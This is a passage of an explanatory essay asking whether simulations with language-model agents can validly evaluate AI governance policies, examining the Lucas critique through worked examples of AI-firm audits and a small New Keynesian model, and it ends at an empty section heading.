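# Can simulations with language model agents validly evaluate AI governance policies?

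## Policy simulations and the Lucas critique

An agent simulation is a computer program in which many simulated actors take turns changing a shared environment. Social scientists have used such programs since the early 1970s to study how neighbourhoods segregate, how epidemics spread and why markets become unstable. For most of that time, programmers specified each actor's behaviour in advance. Since 2023, researchers have increasingly used language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, to generate that behaviour instead. Some now apply the method to AI governance, meaning the laws, audits, standards and voluntary commitments that governments and others use to try to steer AI development. Language models play the AI companies, the regulator, the investors and sometimes the users. The experimenter changes a rule, runs the program again and compares the results.

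Simulations are attractive because a legislature cannot observe the same country both with and without an AI law. They can generate hundreds of counterfactuals, meaning estimates of what would happen under different policies, but these may not be accurate. The most general reason for doubt is older than language models. In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas made the argument now called the Lucas critique. He argued that the models economists then used to advise governments could not provide reliable counterfactuals, however well they forecast, because people change their behaviour when the rules change.

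### How a simulation with language model agents runs

A language model agent is a language model that receives a role, some information and a set of possible actions, and repeatedly chooses what to do next. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable*, describe a simulation as an environment, a set of agents and the rules that connect them. Each agent is a function f: (m, s) → a that turns an incoming message m and the current state s of the environment into an action a. In a policy simulation, the state might include how many firms comply with a law, and the rules would cover enforcement.

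For example, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulated the market for AI models to study benchmarks, the standard tests on which models receive public scores, and what happens when the evaluator keeps its test questions secret. The simulation contains six AI companies, an evaluator, a regulator, a news outlet, four types of funder and 51 groups of customers. Language models play the companies, the regulator and the funders, while fixed rules run the rest. Each round represents a month, and a run lasts 40 rounds.

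Each company agent gets a role prompt in which it is the strategy team of an AI company, competes for market share, and must divide a budget among research, safety and product. A short description of the company follows. "Apex AI" is a lab with a thesis about safety research, and "Spark AI" is a venture-funded start-up that is always slightly short of money. The names are fictional so that the model cannot draw on a real firm's reputation, but the researchers based these two companies on Anthropic and Mistral.

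The program must also supply the agent's memory as text, because a language model retains nothing from one call to the next. In this simulation, the agent ends each month by writing a memo of a sentence or two to its future self, and the program pastes the last two memos into the next prompt. *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025), which simulates agents deciding when to visit a bar that may be crowded, uses an even shorter memory of 280 characters of notes, fed back at every step. Its agents all run on the same model and differ only in their memories and past encounters. Generative Agents, the 2023 project that started much of this work, has a more elaborate design. The program stores an agent's experiences in plain language, retrieves the relevant ones and has the model condense them into general reflections, which inform the agent's plans. *The Energy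 Society* (2026) describes that architecture and notes that a plain log of past actions is enough in simpler settings.

The agent also needs to observe the state of the world. Every month the program writes each company a message with its latest benchmark scores, announcements by competitors, news headlines, its own recent safety incidents, its market share and its funding. A company never sees its rivals' budgets or the true weights behind the test scores. The message also has no section on what the regulator has done, so a company learns of an audit only through its effects.

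The agent then chooses an action. It has to reply in a fixed format that the program can read, giving one of five signals, from "much less" to "much more", for each budget area and each benchmark it wants to prioritise. The reply also contains the memo and up to 250 words of reasoning, which the researchers can inspect afterwards.

Ordinary code then updates the environment. It averages each company's last three budgets, converts the money into model improvements, with diminishing returns, and publishes new scores. It draws safety incidents at random, with lower odds for companies that put more of their budget into safety. The news outlet reports, and some customers switch. The regulator, also a language model, chooses from options ranging from no action to an emergency investigation. One option, an audit, cuts the target's research efficiency by 15% for three rounds. The funders distribute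 their capital last. Money and penalties reach the companies at the start of the following month, when the next round begins.

In one of these runs, the market leader suffered a critical incident and lost 36 percentage points of market share in a single round. The regulator ordered an audit five rounds later, and by round 40 the company had recovered to a share of about 68%. But across 50 runs, the same company finished with anything from 7% to 81% of the market, depending largely on when the accidents happened. To test a policy, the experimenter therefore has to run the simulation many times under the old rule and many times under the new one, ideally with the same random draws for both, and compare the two sets of runs.

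### Older models, with rules written by hand

The classic agent-based model is Thomas Schelling's model of residential segregation, in which each household follows a simple rule about how many neighbours of its own kind it wants. Chen (2026), in *Human-Simulation Interaction*, says the model was important because it showed that even mild discriminatory preferences were enough to produce segregation. Anyone could check this by changing the threshold in the rule and running the model again.

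Few later agent-based models were as persuasive as Schelling's. Larooij and Törnberg (2025) review the criticisms in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* Modellers described their agents as intelligent and adaptive but mostly programmed them with "if-then" statements, often chosen because they seemed sensible, with no clear link to data or theory. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the classic agents had no background knowledge of the world. Schelling's agents, for example, had no concept of a house, while a language model that plays an AI company has been trained on a great deal of text about AI companies.

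Dave and colleagues make the contrast easy to see because they also ran their six companies on hand-written rules. Under those rules, a company moves eight percentage points of its budget from research to safety after a major incident, and the shift fades over the following months. If its market share falls by more than two points in three months, it moves three points from research to product. It also moves two points from research to safety for each time the regulator has acted against it in the last five months, up to a limit of six points.

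Under that last rule, the response is two points per intervention whether the regulator acts on a whim or follows a published schedule, and whether companies regard its audits as a formality or a threat to their survival. A modeller who wants companies to respond differently under a different regime has to write that difference into the rules. With a language model, the experimenter can describe the new regime in words and see what the agent does.

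A drawback of language model agents is that nobody wrote their decision rule, so nobody can read it. Chen points out that older models had a traceable link between assumption and outcome, which the newer ones lose. Choosing language models over hand-written rules can also change a simulation's result. On the question of secret benchmarks, Dave and colleagues found the same direction of effect with both methods on 12 of 13 benchmarks, which is reassuring. But in a small comparison on another question, about evaluators who take money from the companies they test, the two methods gave results with opposite signs for market concentration.

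### What "evaluating a policy" can mean

Larooij and Törnberg quote a standard definition from the simulation literature, under which a model is valid if its output is accurate enough for its intended purpose. It is therefore important to state the purpose, and people who propose to "evaluate" AI policies with simulations have at least three different ones.

The most ambitious use is to predict the size of an effect. Economists and medical researchers call this a treatment effect, the change in an outcome that an intervention causes compared with no intervention. A regulator deciding how many auditors to hire needs such an estimate. Koaik, Gupta and Sheikh (2026), in *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins*, show how a simulation can produce one. They gave a language model ten invented personas of residents of the United Arab Emirates, a date during the COVID-19 pandemic and a score from 0 to 100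 for the strictness of the lockdown. The model returned the probability of various behaviours, and the researchers averaged these and rescaled them to match real mobility data. To get a counterfactual, they changed the strictness score and subtracted one result from the other. In the simulation, 93% of people stayed at home on 15 April 2020 at the actual score of 90, and 73% did at a score of 60, so the simulated effect of the stricter policy is 20 percentage points. Koaik and colleagues say that such comparisons establish plausibility, not causal effects. A reader could have guessed without the simulation that stricter lockdowns keep more people at home, and nothing in the exercise confirms that the effect is 20 points.

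A more modest purpose is to predict the direction of an effect or to rank options. A legislator choosing among three drafts may only need to know which is best. Dave and colleagues stand by the sign and rank order of the effects they report, but treat the magnitudes as products of their settings. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) introduces PolicyCast, a collection of 1,260 AI policies and 711 expert analyses, and scores language models on predicting whether a policy passes, which actors it affects and in which direction. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) proposes simulating many policy options to help human decision-makers set priorities among them, not to replace those decision-makers. Ranking is often much easier than measuring, but when two options have similar effects, ranking them correctly takes almost as much precision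 as measuring both.

The remaining purpose is to find possible effects worth checking by other means. Dave and colleagues found that secret test questions narrowed the gap between a benchmark's scores and user satisfaction on ten benchmarks and widened it on three. They present this as a hypothesis to test on real leaderboards. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) likewise places the value of simulation for AI governance in revealing unintended consequences before a rule takes effect. In *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025), researchers worked with emergency planners, whose simulations produced no forecasts but shaped volunteer training and evacuation procedures. A false alarm wastes only the time spent checking it, so a simulation used this way can be wrong fairly often and still be useful.

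### Lucas's argument

Lucas had the ambitious purpose in view. The large economic models of his day consisted of equations that economists had estimated from past data, and in simplified form they all looked like this:

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t))

Here y(t) is the state of the economy in period t, such as output, prices and employment. The authority controls x(t), for example this year's tax rate, and ε(t) is a random disturbance. The parameters θ describe how strongly people respond, such as how much of an extra dollar they spend or how much more a firm invests when its taxes fall. Economists estimated θ from historical data. To evaluate a policy, they put a new series of values for x into the equation, kept θ fixed and calculated the resulting y.

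Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, objected to leaving θ alone. The numbers in θ summarise decisions, and people had made those decisions with some view of what the authority was likely to do next. If the authority starts to behave differently, a sensible person decides differently, and θ moves. He therefore separated the single action x from the policy rule, the standing rule by which the authority acts, and wrote λ for the parameters of that rule. The action now follows from the rule, the state of the economy and some noise η:

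x(t) = G(y(t), λ, η(t))

and the economy follows

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ(λ), ε(t))

The critique is that θ depends on the policy rule, as the brackets after it show. A change of rule produces different actions x and also changes how people respond to any given action. The usual method accounted for only the first effect. *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models*, which proposed an early repair, makes the similar criticism that standard evaluation lets the policy rule change but does not let expectations respond.

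This claim is stronger than saying that the models were inaccurate. Lucas granted that they forecast well and would get better. As long as the policy rule stays the same, θ stays roughly the same, and if it drifts slowly, the forecaster can estimate it again. A good forecasting record is therefore no evidence that a model can compare policy rules. Lucas called such comparisons invalid "regardless of the performance of these models over the sample period".

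Lucas's example of an investment tax credit, by which a government pays part of the cost of a new machine, shows how large the error can be. Standard estimates assumed that firms would regard any such credit as permanent. But if firms expect the credit to end next year, they have a strong reason to buy machines now. Lucas imagined an economy in which firms already know that the credit is frequent but always temporary. With a cost of capital of 14% and depreciation of 15% a year, he calculated that each switch of the credit from off to on would raise the capital stock that firms want by about seven times as much as the standard assumption implies. For a credit that stays off for five years on average and then on for one, the ratio was 4.5. The standard assumption therefore gets the direction of the effect right but greatly underestimates its size. Lucas assumed that firms adjust fully within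 a year, and noted that slower adjustment would probably lower the ratio.

How well anyone can forecast the response to a policy change depends a good deal on how the authority makes the change. Lucas did not assume that people can foresee policy, so if the authority changes course through a series of unannounced decisions, they find out gradually, and no outsider can predict how θ will move in the meantime. If the authority announces a new rule and people understand it, they and the observer expect the same policy, and there is some hope of a forecast. Lucas concluded that governments that wish to forecast how citizens will respond must take them "into their confidence".

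The historical case that gave the critique its force was the Phillips curve, the observation that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. The large models of the time implied that a government could make use of this and buy permanently lower unemployment with permanently higher inflation. Lucas showed how the pattern could be perfectly real in the data and useless as a guide to policy. Suppose that producers see the price of their own product at once but learn about the general price level only later. When all prices rise unexpectedly, each producer partly mistakes this for a rise in the relative price of its own product, and makes more. In symbols:

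output above trend = b × (inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose b is 0.5 and inflation has averaged 2% for years, so everybody expects 2%. A year of 4% inflation raises output to 1% above trend, and an economist who plots the data will find a reliable relation between inflation and output. If the government then raises inflation to 4% permanently, producers come to expect 4%, the term in brackets falls to zero, and output returns to trend while inflation stays at 4%.

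### A worked example: auditing AI firms

The same thing can happen with an AI law, and a made-up case with round numbers shows every step.

A law requires AI firms to carry out safety tests. Compliance costs differ from firm to firm, and they range evenly from zero to $10 million, so that a tenth of all firms have costs below $1 million, two tenths below $2 million, and so on. A firm that skips the tests pays a fine of $20 million if the regulator audits it, and nothing otherwise. Each firm compares its cost with the fine it expects to pay:

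comply if cost < expected audit probability × $20 million

For years the regulator has audited about 10% of firms, with unannounced variation: 6% one year, then 13%, 9%, 12% and 10%. Firms have to decide whether to comply before they can know that year's rate, so their best guess is always the average, 10%. The expected fine is therefore 0.10 × $20 million = $2 million. The 20% of firms with compliance costs below $2 million comply every year, whether the regulator audits 6% of firms or 13%.

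An analyst now gets hold of the data and fits a line to them:

compliance = a + b × audit rate

The audit rate changes while compliance stays the same, so the estimates are zero for b and 20% for a, and the analyst reports that audits have no effect. The estimated relation is reduced-form, meaning that it relates observed quantities statistically but leaves out the decisions behind them. It fits the past data exactly.

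The regulator then announces that from next year it will audit 40% of firms, permanently, and the firms believe it. The fitted line predicts compliance of 20% + 0 × 40% = 20%. But the expected fine is now 0.40 × $20 million = $8 million, so every firm with costs below $8 million complies, and compliance rises to 80%, which is 60 percentage points above the prediction.

The analyst's line correctly estimates a different effect, that of auditing more or fewer firms than they expected. That effect is zero because the firms have already decided whether to comply, and more years of the same data would only confirm it. The problem could remain even if past audit rates had reached 40%. If the regulator had once audited 40% of firms without telling anyone beforehand, compliance that year would still have been 20%, and the analyst would have been even more confident.

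In Lucas's notation, x is the audit rate in a given year and λ is the rule that sets it. The response θ(λ) is the share of firms that comply given what they expect, which rises from 20% under the old rule to 80% under the new one. If the audit rate kept varying without notice, but now around 40%, an analyst with data only from years under the new rule would again find that compliance doesn't change with the audit rate, though it would now stay at 80% instead of 20%.

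An analyst who relies on the line will get the ranking of the options backwards, as well as the size of the effect. Because audits cost money, the analyst will conclude that a 40% audit rate is worse than a 10% rate and that abolishing audits is best. Announcing that plan would reduce the expected fine to zero, and nobody would comply.

Someone who knows the costs and the decision rule avoids all this, because they can solve the firm's problem again with a new expectation. The table below can be calculated without data on past audits.

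| Audit rate that firms expect | Expected fine | Share of firms that comply |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | 0% |
| 10% | $2 million | 20% |
| 25% | $5 million | 50% |
| 40% | $8 million | 80% |
| 50% | $10 million | 100% |

Economists call this kind of model structural. They use the term "deep parameters" for quantities, such as the compliance costs, that they assume stay the same when the rule changes.

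The table rests on two assumptions. The first is that firms believe the announcement. If they suspect that the regulator will never find the staff, and expect 25% instead of the promised 40%, compliance stops at 50%. The second is that costs stay the same. If the new rule creates a market for cheap testing services, and costs now range from zero to only $8 million, every firm complies. So the structural calculation can fail too, but it fails because of specific assumptions that one can identify and investigate.

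The analyst could also have predicted compliance correctly from past data if the regulator had announced each audit rate in advance and firms had believed it. Suppose it had announced rates of 5%, 10% and 15% in successive periods. Compliance would have been 10%, 20% and 30%, and a line fitted to these data would have had a slope of two and correctly predicted 80% compliance at an audit rate of 40%. The line would still have failed at audit rates above 50%, where it predicts that more than 100% of firms comply. Lucas allowed that an economist can hope to estimate how θ depends on λ from past rule changes that people understood, but AI governance has very few past rule changes to learn from.

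An experimenter could replace the firms with a hundred language model agents, give each a compliance cost between zero and $10 million, tell them about the fine and the past audits, and find that about 20 comply, which matches the record. Two different processes could produce this result. The model might multiply the audit rate by the fine and compare the result with its cost, in which case announcing a 40% audit rate would raise the number of compliant agents to 80. Or it might reproduce a pattern from its training text, in which most firms under weak enforcement do not comply, and then the announcement could leave the number near 20 or move it almost anywhere. Both processes fit the old data equally well, so those data cannot show which one is at work. *LLM Economist* (2025), however, which simulates tax policy with agents who vote on who sets the taxes, claims that this arrangement mitigates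 the Lucas critique.

A simulation can also fail simply because its agents aren't told about a policy change. Companies in the simulation by Dave and colleagues get no regular report of the regulator's actions. This did little harm in a study of benchmarks, but an experimenter who borrowed the design to test a 40% audit rule would first have to announce the rule in the monthly message, perhaps under industry news. Otherwise the agents would have no reason to expect the audit rate to change, however well they could reason.

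## How macroeconomists answered the critique

Most macroeconomists accepted Lucas's logic and changed what they estimated. They tried to measure what makes firms invest, such as the costs they face and the policies they expect, rather than how much investment usually follows a tax cut. Such a model is structural, like the table of compliance costs and expected fines in the audit example. To evaluate a policy, an economist writes down people's goals and constraints, estimates the deep parameters, replaces the old policy rule with the new one, solves again for everyone's behaviour and compares the outcomes.

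Anyone who simulates AI policy with agents is attempting something similar, and economists have had several decades to find out where the method fails. They have found two ways to estimate counterfactuals with less theory, but each works only for certain kinds of policy change.

### From Marschak to DSGE models

The idea is older than Lucas's paper. In 1953 the economist Jacob Marschak pointed out that a government predicting the effects of its decisions has to allow for changes in the structure of the economy, including those it causes. He used the example of a monopolist that pays a tax. As long as the tax stays the same, the firm can learn its most profitable level of output from experience, without knowing its demand and cost curves separately. Once the tax changes, the firm needs the curves to work out the new level.

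Leonid Hurwicz added a qualification in 1962. He called a relation structural if it survives an intervention, so a relation can be structural for one intervention and not for another. *How Structural Are Structural Parameters?* (Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez, 2008) quotes his remark that "the concept of structure is relative to the domain of modifications anticipated". In the audit example, compliance costs are structural for a change in the audit rate but not for a subsidy to testing services.

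A structural model also has to specify what people expect, which economists can rarely observe. In the 1970s many economists adopted the hypothesis of rational expectations, which assumes that people make the forecasts the model implies, given the policy rule. This let them calculate how expectations would change under a new rule instead of guessing. Econometricians such as Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent then worked out how to estimate preferences and costs from past data, assuming that people had forecast in this way. The approach relies on the strong assumption that people understand a new rule as soon as it takes effect.

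In 1982 Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott put these elements into a model of a whole economy, in which changes in technology caused booms and recessions, and monetary policy had no role. New Keynesian economists later added firms that cannot adjust their prices immediately, so that the central bank's interest rate affects output. Models in this family are called dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models. They are dynamic because today's decisions depend on the expected future, stochastic because random shocks hit the economy, and general because they solve for all markets together. By 2007, the institutions estimating them included the US Federal Reserve, the European Central Bank and the central banks of Canada, Sweden and Spain, according to Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez.

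### A small model solved under two rules

McKay and Wolf (2023), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, use a textbook New Keynesian model with three equations, which is small enough to solve by hand. Output y, inflation π and the interest rate i are all measured in percentage points above or below their normal levels, and values for t+1 are what people expect for the next period:

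y(t) = y(t+1) − (1/γ) × (i(t) − π(t+1))

π(t) = κ × y(t) + β × π(t+1) + u(t)

i(t) = φ × π(t)

The first equation describes households, who spend less today if the interest rate exceeds expected inflation, and more if they expect a stronger economy. The parameter γ measures how reluctant they are to shift spending over time. The second describes firms, which raise prices when demand is strong or when they expect inflation. κ measures how strongly prices respond to demand, β is the weight firms put on the future, and u is a cost shock such as a jump in energy prices. The third is the policy rule, under which the central bank raises the interest rate by φ points for each point of inflation.

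An economist would estimate γ, κ and β by looking for the values that make output, inflation and interest rates move together in the model as they did in the real economy. To illustrate with round numbers, suppose the estimates are γ = 1, κ = 0.5 and β = 1, and the central bank has followed a rule with φ = 2. A cost shock now adds 1.6 points to inflation in each of two periods and then disappears.

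The solution starts with period 2 and works back to period 1. In period 2 people expect everything to be normal afterwards, so output equals −i, which is −2π. Inflation is then 0.5 × (−2π) + 1.6, which gives π = 0.8, an interest rate of 1.6 and output of −1.6. In period 1 people foresee these outcomes, and the same equations give inflation of 1.0, an interest rate of 2.0 and output of −2.8.

The central bank now considers a much tougher rule, with φ = 6. The economist keeps γ, κ and β unchanged and solves the model again with the new φ. For comparison, the last row of the table shows what happens if the bank applies the new rule but people keep expecting the old one, so that the bank's behaviour surprises them in both periods.

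| | Interest rate, period 1 | Inflation, period 1 | Output, period 1 | Interest rate, period 2 | Inflation, period 2 | Output, period 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old rule | 2.0 | 1.0 | −2.8 | 1.6 | 0.8 | −1.6 |
| New rule, expected | 1.5 | 0.25 | −3.5 | 2.4 | 0.4 | −2.4 |
| New rule, unexpected | 3.0 | 0.5 | −3.8 | 2.4 | 0.4 | −2.4 |

If people expect the new rule, the bank raises the interest rate less in period 1 than it did under the old rule, even though it now reacts three times as strongly to inflation. The prospect of high rates in period 2 has already held down spending and prices. An analyst who held expectations fixed would predict twice the correct inflation and interest rate in period 1.

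The correct answer also requires κ to stay at 0.5 when φ goes from 2 to 6. In New Keynesian models, κ depends on how often firms reset their prices, and it isn't obvious why firms would keep resetting them at the same rate under a central bank that treats inflation so differently.

### Do deep parameters stay fixed?

In a *Comment* on a paper by Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez, Frank Schorfheide writes that policy analysis with DSGE models assumes that preferences, technology and the behaviour of shocks stay the same when policy changes. Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez tested this assumption on US data from 1955 to 2000. They estimated a medium-sized DSGE model in which selected parameters could drift from quarter to quarter, and the people in the model knew about the drift and took it into account.

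The central bank's response to inflation changed a great deal. It was only slightly above one for most of the 1950s and 1960s, rose steeply after Paul Volcker became chairman of the Federal Reserve in 1979, and reached six in one quarter of the early 1980s. The method is supposed to handle such a change in the policy rule, but the pricing parameters changed too. The model assumes that each firm has a fixed chance per quarter of setting its best price, whatever the economy is doing. When the researchers let this chance vary, the average time between such decisions fell as inflation rose in the late 1960s and 1970s, and lengthened again as inflation came down.

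This makes economic sense, since an outdated price costs a firm more when inflation is high. But it means that firms decide how often to change prices in response to conditions, including those the central bank creates, whereas the model had treated that frequency as fixed. Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez concluded that structural parameters are "less so than we often claim". They acknowledged that their evidence was limited. They had 184 quarterly observations, let only one parameter drift at a time, kept the size of the shocks constant, and left out energy prices, which could have caused some of the apparent drift. So their results are good evidence that this model of pricing is wrong, but weaker evidence that monetary policy caused the change.

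*Labor-Market Heterogeneity, Aggregation, and the Lucas Critique* (Chang, Kim and Schorfheide, 2010) avoided that ambiguity by using an artificial economy, where the researchers knew the true effect of every policy. Its households differ in wealth and productivity, cannot fully insure themselves against bad luck, and choose between working a fixed number of hours and not working. The researchers used the economy's total output, consumption and employment to estimate a standard DSGE model with a single representative household.

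The simple model fitted 200 quarters of data well, with odds of roughly ten billion to one (e^23) in its favour over a flexible statistical model. Chang and colleagues then changed taxes and transfers in the artificial economy and estimated the simple model again. The elasticity of labour supply, a supposedly deep parameter that measures how strongly work responds to wages, was 2.14 under the original policy, 1.22 under the tax and transfer policy of 1960, and 3.58 when transfers to households rose from 36% to 50% of government spending. The estimates differed even though each household's preferences stayed the same, because the policies changed how many households were close to indifferent between working and not working, and the total response depends on those households.

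The next table compares the true effects on welfare with the simple model's predictions, which use the parameters it had under the original policy. The table gives both as the permanent percentage change in consumption that would be equally good or bad for households.

| Policy change | Predicted effect on welfare (90% interval) | True effect |
|---|---|---|
| Labour tax cut from 29% to 22% | +6.60 to +6.68 | +4.51 |
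| Capital tax raised from 35% to 47% | −3.52 to −3.25 | −2.61 |
| Transfers raised from 36% to 50% of spending | +3.10 to +3.18 | +5.80 |
| Return to the fiscal policy of 1960 | +0.16 to +0.44 | −3.09 |
| Switch to the fiscal policy of 2004 | +3.75 to +3.79 | +4.07 |

None of the true effects falls inside its interval. The model ranks the labour tax cut as the best policy, although higher transfers are better, and it predicts a small gain from the 1960 policy, which is the worst of the five. The intervals are narrow because they reflect only uncertainty in the parameter estimates, not the possibility that the policy changes the parameters. When Chang and colleagues allowed for such changes, the intervals for the tax cut and the higher transfers widened enough to include the true effects on output and consumption, but still missed those on hours worked and welfare.

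How badly structural models fail depends on the case, so I would not conclude from this that they are useless. In a version of the artificial economy where households could work any number of hours, the labour supply elasticity stayed at 0.37 or 0.38 under every policy tried. Chang and colleagues also describe a 2009 experiment by Timothy Cogley and Takeshi Yagihashi, in which the parameters of a simplified price-setting model changed with monetary policy, but the model still led to good policy recommendations.

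### How much the critique matters in real data

Many Keynesian economists doubted from the start that the critique mattered much in practice. Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues show in *Reacting to the Lucas Critique* that in the 1970s and 1980s these economists treated it as an empirical question. They accepted that a policy change could in principle shift the estimated relations, but wanted evidence that it had done so, and by enough to matter.

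Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, reviewed every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's paper and found virtually no evidence to support the critique. They relied on a test for super exogeneity, in which researchers find a period when the policy rule clearly changed and check whether the estimated relation changed with it. If the relation stayed the same, people's behaviour did not depend on the rule as Lucas feared. Ericsson and Irons found that the relation for money demand in the United Kingdom stayed the same, and they pointed to many other studies with similar results.

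In 2001 Jesper Lindé objected that the test had little power to detect the problem in samples of realistic length, even when he generated the data from an artificial economy in which the critique holds by construction. In 2005 Glenn Rudebusch offered a different explanation for the stable relations. He found that in plausible forward-looking models, changes in monetary policy as large as those in recent US history shift the estimated relations only a little. The relations should therefore look stable in the data even if Lucas was right.

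Structural models did not clearly do better either. Arturo Estrella and Jeffrey Fuhrer reported in 2003 that some forward-looking models, which are supposed to remain stable when policy changes, were less stable than older models based on past data alone.

Rudebusch's explanation seems the most useful for policy analysis because it ties the reliability of the old relations to the size of the policy change. A central bank that adjusts its rule as much as it has before can probably rely on those relations, but a country introducing its first licensing regime for AI developers has no such grounds, because its data include no similar change.

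### Policy changes too small to look like a new rule

If small policy changes do little harm to the old relations, an analyst can study only those. In 1995, Christopher Sims and Tao Zha proposed a method that needs only the measured effect of one kind of policy surprise. The analyst imposes a new surprise in every period, each just large enough to make the central bank behave as the new rule requires. For the small New Keynesian model, this method gives the inflation forecast of 0.5 in the last row of the table. The forecast is wrong because people in the calculation never come to expect the new rule.

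Leeper and Zha argued in 2003 that the mistake is tolerable if the surprises are small. People who have often seen the central bank deviate from its rule by a quarter of a point will not infer a new rule from one more such deviation. The approach therefore needs a record of past deviations to show what is ordinary, and a policy that stays within that range in both size and duration. A regulator that usually audits between 6% and 13% of AI firms could use the approach to study a year at 12%, but not a permanent rate of 40% or even ten years in a row at 13%, because firms would eventually infer that the rule had changed.

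This rules out many of the policies that governments most want to evaluate. Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, encountered this limit when they asked what interest rates the Federal Reserve should have chosen for 2006 and 2007, given the data available at the end of 2005. Under the surprise method, the best path had substantially higher rates than the actual one. But it required large surprises for several quarters in a row, and they concede that this makes it less credible that the public would have kept being surprised.

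### Counterfactuals from policy news

McKay and Wolf found a way to allow for expectations without estimating a structural model. Their method uses the measured effects of announcements about how the central bank will deviate from its rule. If people care only about the interest rates they expect, they will respond the same way whether a given path of rates comes from a new rule or from the old rule plus announced deviations. The analyst can therefore look for announcements that produce the same expected rates as the new rule.

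The small New Keynesian model shows how this works. Suppose an analyst knows none of its equations but has measured the effects of two kinds of event under the old rule:

- A surprise deviation of one point today raises today's interest rate by 0.5 and lowers today's inflation by 0.25. (The rate rises by less than a point because the bank also reacts to the lower inflation.)
- News today of a one-point deviation next period raises next period's interest rate by 0.5 and lowers next period's inflation by 0.25. It also lowers today's inflation by 0.3125 and today's interest rate by 0.625, because people react in advance.

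The analyst also knows how the cost shock plays out under the old rule, with interest rates of 2.0 and 1.6 and inflation of 1.0 and 0.8. Call the surprise a and the news b. The new rule requires the interest rate to be six times inflation in both periods:

2.0 + 0.5a − 0.625b = 6 × (1.0 − 0.25a − 0.3125b)

1.6 + 0.5b = 6 × (0.8 − 0.25b)

The second equation gives b = 1.6, and the first then gives a = 1. Inflation in period 1 is 1.0 − 0.25 − 0.5 = 0.25, which exactly matches the result from solving the full model under the new rule. The analyst calculated this without knowing γ, κ, β or even the old φ. The essential difference from Sims and Zha's method is that both events happen in period 1, so people already expect the new behaviour in period 2 when they make their first decisions.

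McKay and Wolf prove, under some demanding assumptions, that this works for a broad class of models, including many of the large ones that central banks use. One assumption is that policy affects people only through the expected path of the instrument, here the interest rate. This fails if people also learn something from the policy. In Lucas's account of the Phillips curve, for example, the policy rule affects how producers interpret a rise in their own prices. An AI regulator could cause the same problem if firms took a sudden increase in audits as a sign that the regulator had discovered a new danger.

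The method also assumes that responses are linear, so that an announcement twice as large has twice the effect, whatever the state of the economy. McKay and Wolf say this assumption suits comparing rules for stabilising an economy around its usual level. It is less suitable for policies that change that level, such as a new inflation target.

The method also needs a lot of data. My example has two periods and needs two kinds of event. A rule that affects expectations over 20 quarters needs 20 kinds, each with a different pattern over time, and economists have measured only a handful. McKay and Wolf therefore choose the combination of available events that comes closest to the new rule. They tried this with two well-known series of US monetary policy shocks, one with short-lived effects on interest rates and one with more gradual effects. They imitated four of five alternative policies quite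 accurately, including a target for nominal GDP, but not a fixed interest rate.

Even a valid method leaves the policymaker with uncertain estimates, a problem Kitagawa and Martinalli took up in October 2026. Analysts usually insert their best estimates into the calculation and treat them as true. The alternative is a Bayes rule, which chooses the policy with the lowest expected loss across all the parameter values that the data leave plausible. In simulations, the Bayes rule had the lower risk for at least 95% of those values. The usual approach had a median expected regret (the extra loss compared with the best possible choice) almost eight times as high when policy came as a surprise, and three times as high when the bank announced it. When applied to 2006 and 2007, the Bayes rule recommended raising rates and then partly reversing the increase, with either method. The usual approach's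 recommendation changed shape and even sign between the two methods.

### What a policy simulator needs

A simulator that compares policy rules needs agents that form expectations about the rule. The experimenter has to be able to change what the agents expect separately from what the authority does, and should run both an announced and an unannounced version of each policy. If the two versions give the same result, either expectations don't matter for that policy or the agents are ignoring the announcement, and the experimenter has to find out which. Varying how strongly the agents believe the announcement also helps, because rational expectations is an extreme case, and people's expectations about a real law will rarely match it in the law's first year.

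Hurwicz's point about structure applies to the simulator's environment as well as its agents. Every simulation holds something fixed, and its designer should be able to say for which policies that is reasonable. In the simulation by Dave and colleagues, for example, every audit reduces a company's research efficiency by the same fixed amount. That may be reasonable when audits are rare. If a new law made them routine, companies would probably hire compliance staff and keep better records, and each audit would disrupt them less. Better agents would not fix this, because agents cannot change a number set in the code.

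Researchers can test a simulator by calibrating it on data from before a real rule change and checking whether it predicts what happened afterwards. This is a better test than fit to past data, which was misleading in the experiment by Chang and colleagues. The change should be about as large as the one under study, because Rudebusch's results suggest that a small one would hardly distinguish a good simulator from a bad one. The simulator should also get the variety among actors right, especially the number who are close to changing their minds. In the audit example, raising the expected fine from $2 million to $8 million matters only to firms with compliance costs between those amounts. If every simulated firm had the average cost of $5 million, the simulation would predict that compliance jumps from zero to 100%.

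McKay and Wolf's method suggests that a simulator's agents might not need realistic motives if they responded to announcements as real actors do. Researchers could check this against measured responses to past announcements. Monetary economists have hundreds of interest rate decisions to use for such a check, but most AI laws are too new to have produced a comparable record. Many proposed AI rules would also create new institutions, which is closer to changing an economy's usual level than to stabilising the economy around that level. For those rules, a simulator's forecasts depend on its account of why firms comply, and its uncertainty ranges should include the possibility that the new rule changes those reasons.

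## The case that agents able to reason about a new rule escape much of the critique

An economist who uses a structural model to evaluate a new rule has to solve for everyone's behaviour again. A language model agent might do much of this work itself once the experimenter describes the rule to it. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2026) argues that such agents are less exposed to the Lucas critique than older agent-based models or economic theory, because they reason flexibly about a changed environment instead of following hard-coded rules. *General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2025) goes further in a footnote, calling the agents less susceptible to the critique, "if at all".

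### The argument in steps

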